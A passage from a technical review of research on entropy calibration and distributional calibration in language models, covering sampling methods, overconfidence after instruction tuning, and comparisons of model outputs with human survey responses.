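The square root comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the divergence of the whole text, Tε. With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the bound is 15.3 nats. This is more than the maximum entropy of a token, so the bound guarantees nothing about generations of this length, even when the log loss is low.

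As a remedy, the paper also proposes raising the probability of each whole text to a power and rescaling, with the power chosen to minimise log loss. As with the single distributions in the section on entropy, the best power makes the entropy equal the log loss, and it can't make the log loss worse. Rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. A version that needs less computation looks only one token ahead and makes a token more or less likely depending on how uncertain the next prediction would be. Entropy calibration lowered the perplexity of one LSTM's generated text by about 20 points.

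### Larger models have nearly the same problem

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2025 with 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The comparison used 5,000 examples of each kind.

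On human text, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly from the start of a passage to its end. In generated text, entropy started near the log loss and then climbed. It climbed about equally fast in small and large models for Wikipedia and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

Cao and colleagues summarise how error changes with model size using a scaling exponent c. The error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power c. On average, c was about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have about 11% less error on text and about half the error on code.

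Their explanation concerns rare tokens. Suppose token frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. Among m training tokens, those that appear exactly once mostly have a probability near 1/m, which puts them at a rank of about m^(1/α). The number of such singletons therefore grows like m^(1/α), and their share of the training data changes like

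$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In the simplified theory, a model derails when it emits a singleton, because it has learned almost nothing about what follows. If α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary text, the share hardly falls as m grows, because more data keep adding new rare tokens.

| Data | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
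| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The theory correctly predicts the contrast between text and code, but three datasets can't establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The Wikipedia prediction is also doubtful, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, over which a power law with α below 1 has no finite sum. In the theory, m is the amount of data, but the experiments varied the number of parameters. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of more data.

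Samples from Qwen2.5-14B show how generated text changes with entropy. One continuation at 0.07 nats per token was a fluent encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. Cao and colleagues note that texts with such low entropy are either repetitive or copied from the training data. Passages at about 2.5 nats were mostly readable, those at 5 nats were incoherent strings of words, and text at 7.6 nats was a string of broken code and symbols.

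### What lower temperature does and doesn't fix

Users rarely see incoherent text because they don't sample from the raw distribution. The simplest adjustment is temperature, τ, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one word has a probability of 20% and the only alternative has 80%, τ = 0.8 lowers the 20% to 15%. Implausible tokens become much rarer, so fewer texts become incoherent.

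Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 on every model family except Pythia. Entropy fell and log loss rose every time. The temperature that brought the entropy calibration error to zero was similar for models of different sizes.

The best power described earlier removes the error and lowers the log loss, but it applies to whole texts. Lowering the temperature sharpens predictions one token at a time, which raises the log loss. Log loss is computed only on predictions after human-written passages, where a base model's spread is already about right, so sharpening those predictions makes them worse. The excess entropy arises after the model's own mistakes, and a lower temperature reduces it only by sharpening every prediction.

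Zero entropy calibration error therefore does not prove that a model's distribution is correct. By the entropy identity, a model with zero error still has an entropy gap equal to its forward divergence from human text. If lowering the temperature has raised the log loss, it has raised that divergence by the same amount, so the adjusted model is further from human text by this measure than the base model was. Repetitive texts and gibberish can also cancel out in the average.

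Instruction tuning, which trains a base model further to follow requests, similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. In some of the largest models, it turned an excess of entropy into a deficit. But the dependence on model size wasn't consistent between families, and in Llama 3 tuning seemed to increase the error. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer settings, so I wouldn't conclude much from the Llama 3 result.

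Truncation is the other common adjustment. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set with a total probability of at least p, and min-p keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a given fraction of the highest one. The top-p set is the highest-density region of the next-token distribution. If a model were exactly right and each set held 90% of the mass, a human text of 100 tokens would stay inside all 100 sets with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Truncation that looks mild at each step therefore removes almost every human text from the model's support, giving it a probability of zero and an infinite log loss.

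Cao and colleagues prove that it is theoretically feasible to lower the entropy without increasing log loss, if one can accurately predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token. Their procedure makes tokens that lead to high future entropy less likely, but it is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, January 2026) made the idea practical. Its method, EPIC, estimates the entropy H of the next few steps and multiplies each token's probability by e^(−αH). Bounds on H let it skip most of the vocabulary. Language-model judges preferred EPIC's stories and summaries to those from top-k, top-p and min-p sampling, and it did better on school mathematics problems.

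The theory guarantees matching look-ahead entropy only after passages in which a human wrote everything but the last token, so a whole generated text may still have the wrong entropy. With a positive α, the weighting e^(−αH) always favours tokens with lower future entropy, including those that lead into a loop, although Ahmed and Singh describe it as a guard against repetition as well as gibberish.

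### Valid tokens in the wrong order or proportions

When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile". *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and traces such failures to two properties of the next-token distribution. The study covers 14 models, tested in May 2026 and mostly from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

A token is valid if some acceptable text continues from it. A distribution is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable texts that start with it. Shape calibration implies order calibration, but not the other way round.

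Suppose a model ranks four valid tokens first, with probabilities of 90%, 6%, 2% and 1%, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1%. Suppose also that the shape of the distribution is wrong because the first token has too much probability. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which gives the invalid tokens 87% of the total because there are so many of them. If we keep only the top four tokens first, the same temperature gives them 66%, 17%, 10% and 7%. A shape error is therefore easy to reduce if we know how many tokens are valid, but no cutoff can separate valid tokens from invalid ones if they are interleaved in the ranking.

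Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how well a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones in open-ended tasks. They forced the model to use a particular token, let it finish the text with the most likely tokens, and had Qwen3.5-35B judge the result. In one story that began with "In", the token that made "Inebriated" had rank 507 and led to a good sentence, while the token at rank 508 led to a bad one. "Darth", at rank 35,007, was also valid. Across ten prompts, every cutoff either dropped valid tokens or admitted invalid ones, and the trade-off got worse at the second and third token. Losses multiply across steps, so a cutoff that keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps keeps only 0.5% of the valid texts.

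Across nine sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, the trade-off improved slightly as models grew, but the share of valid continuations they kept at 80% precision stayed low and showed no clear trend. That comparison used only three prompts. The judge agreed with human labels 81% of the time, and mislabelling a fifth of the tokens at random would make valid and invalid tokens look interleaved even in a perfect ranking. I therefore put more weight on the tasks that needed no judge.

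Those tasks, such as naming a random US state or writing a few random digits, have known valid answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told the sampler how many tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then produced every US state equally often and gave no invalid answers, so it had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones and only the probabilities it gave them were wrong. The four model families tested often came close to this result with unrestricted digits. A gap remained when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, which suggests that the models ranked some tokens wrongly as well.

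Both definitions treat all valid texts as equally desirable. That is reasonable for random digits, but human writing isn't uniform. A model that exactly matched the distribution of human stories would begin far more stories with "Once upon a time" than with "Inebriated", so it would fail the shape test. It might even fail the order test, since a common typo can be more frequent than a rare but correct word. These measures therefore measure how far a model is from maximum variety, not from p(y|x).

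### Confidence in answers after instruction tuning

Multiple-choice questions have a definite correct answer, so low entropy is a fault only if the model is wrong too often. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

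*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured expected calibration error (ECE) for two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The base models had an average ECE of 6 percentage points. Instruction tuning raised it to 19, and putting the questions into the chat format that tuned models normally use raised it to 22. Accuracy improved by only 3.7 points with the first change and 1.1 with the second. The paper describes an average over all four answer options, but the numbers presumably refer to the chosen answer alone, because values as large as the 42 points for Gemma 3 4B would otherwise be impossible.

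A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared in the model's own turn rather than the user's. The question and answer were the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from evidence about the answer.

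The pattern extends to languages that the tuning data probably didn't include. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (January 2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned three base models and tested them on a 42-language version of MMLU. The rows below show the results for OpenHermes, one of the tuning datasets. The entropies must be in bits, since some exceed 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options.

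| Model | Accuracy | Answer entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, base | 33% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Gemma2-2B, tuned | 37% | 0.95 | 0.317 |
| Gemma2-2B, tuned with label smoothing | 37% | 1.67 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 35% | 1.86 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 37% | 1.56 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 43% | 1.59 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 44% | 1.35 | 0.071 |

Label smoothing mixes a 10% share of the uniform distribution into the training target, which otherwise gives the correct token a probability of 1. It kept the entropy higher and the ECE lower with almost no loss of accuracy. But tuning didn't do harm in every case. On a second test, with up to ten options, Mistral's ECE fell after tuning and Llama's entropy rose.

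*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) examined whether higher confidence in the answer goes along with less varied text. It compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions. In all nine comparisons, the tuned version had lower answer entropy and a higher ECE, computed from answer probabilities. On MMLU, Mistral's ECE rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points while its accuracy stayed at about 60%.

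Confidence stated in words also rose every time, but its ECE fell in six of the nine cases. Some base models had been very underconfident. On one test, Qwen2.5's stated confidence averaged 27% although 85% of its answers were right, so the increase brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

Tuning changed the models' explanations of their answers less uniformly. Proskurina and colleagues generated five explanations per question. The share of distinct word pairs, which is higher when text is less repetitive, fell in some comparisons and rose in others, but the five explanations became more similar to one another in all nine. To rule out simpler causes, they then looked only at questions where a model chose the same answer before and after tuning, and cut the explanations to equal length. Mistral and Llama still used more distinct word pairs after tuning, and each model's explanations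 were still more alike. Both measures compare only wording, so they can't show whether the reasoning also became less varied.

### Human answers as a reference

All these comparisons lack an estimate of p itself. For some prompts we can get one by asking many people the same question.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia base models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with human completions of 3,085 unfinished English sentences, each with at least 100 responses giving the next word. Larger models generally matched the human responses better, but even the best one spread its probability too widely. It gave words chosen by about 75% of people a probability of only about 25%. Some of its probability went to words that nobody in the sample gave, but restricting it to the human responses didn't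 remove the problem. People completing an isolated sentence in an experiment may choose different words from people writing web pages and books, so some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from a poorly fitted model.

In opinion surveys, the more common error is too little spread. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026) gives an example from a ten-point question related to religion. Middle-aged American men gave answers across the whole scale, and 37% chose 10. A model answering as one of these men put 90% of its probability on 5. However the other 10% was distributed, the model's entropy was no higher than that of 1.7 equally likely answers.

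The result depends heavily on how one obtains the model's distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, August 2026) compared two methods on 59 questions about economics from a Pew Research Center survey. In the first, the model answered many times as if it were a person being interviewed, and a second model sorted the replies into the four answer options. In the second, the model stated the percentages it expected for the population. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over the general population and six demographic groups.

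| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The sampled answers of the tuned models score much worse than a uniform distribution over the four options, which scores 0.27, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 to increase variety. The base models hardly beat the uniform distribution by this measure, but they do clearly better on the Wasserstein distance (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58), which penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only with the second method, had the lowest distance, at 0.14.

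So a tuned model can describe a distribution fairly well and still fail to sample from it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026) found the same with questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated a distribution, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. We don't know whether base versions of the most capable models would sample better, because developers don't release those versions.

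Tuning isn't harmful for every question. *SimBench* (October 2025) sorted its test questions by the entropy of the human answers. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B did best where people mostly agreed, and their advantage shrank as human opinions became more diverse. We would expect this if tuning sharpens predictions regardless of how much people disagree.

Some studies compare only the spread. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (August 2026) divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers for each question. The median ratio was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets and 0.99 in a fourth, the American National Election Studies. But a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of a good fit, because Prediction B, whose peaks are half as wide as they should be, would have a ratio of 0.96.

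Another option is the collision probability, the chance that two random people give the same answer. If m_a of m respondents chose answer a, the estimate is

$$\hat C = \frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Unlike an entropy computed from counts, this estimate of collision probability is right on average for any number of respondents above one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) divides the model's collision probability by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers have too little variety. Before fine-tuning on survey answers, three of the four models had too little variety on all three surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it fell back. Like entropy, the ratio does not depend on which answer gets which probability.

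Small human samples are also an imprecise reference. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, some demographic groups have only 15 respondents, while others have 350. If ten answers are equally common in the population, a model that matched the population exactly would still have a total variation distance of about 0.3 from the answers of 15 people, and about 0.06 from those of 350.

A model can follow differences between situations and still do worse than a forecast that ignores them. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested this on a shopping survey. Several models predicted well how promotions change the relative popularity of brands, with correlations above 0.85. For the quantity people would buy, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.77. But no model matched the human distribution of quantities as well as a baseline that gave the same overall distribution in every situation, much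 like the climatological forecaster. The models' answers varied too little within each situation, and this error outweighed the benefit of their better averages.
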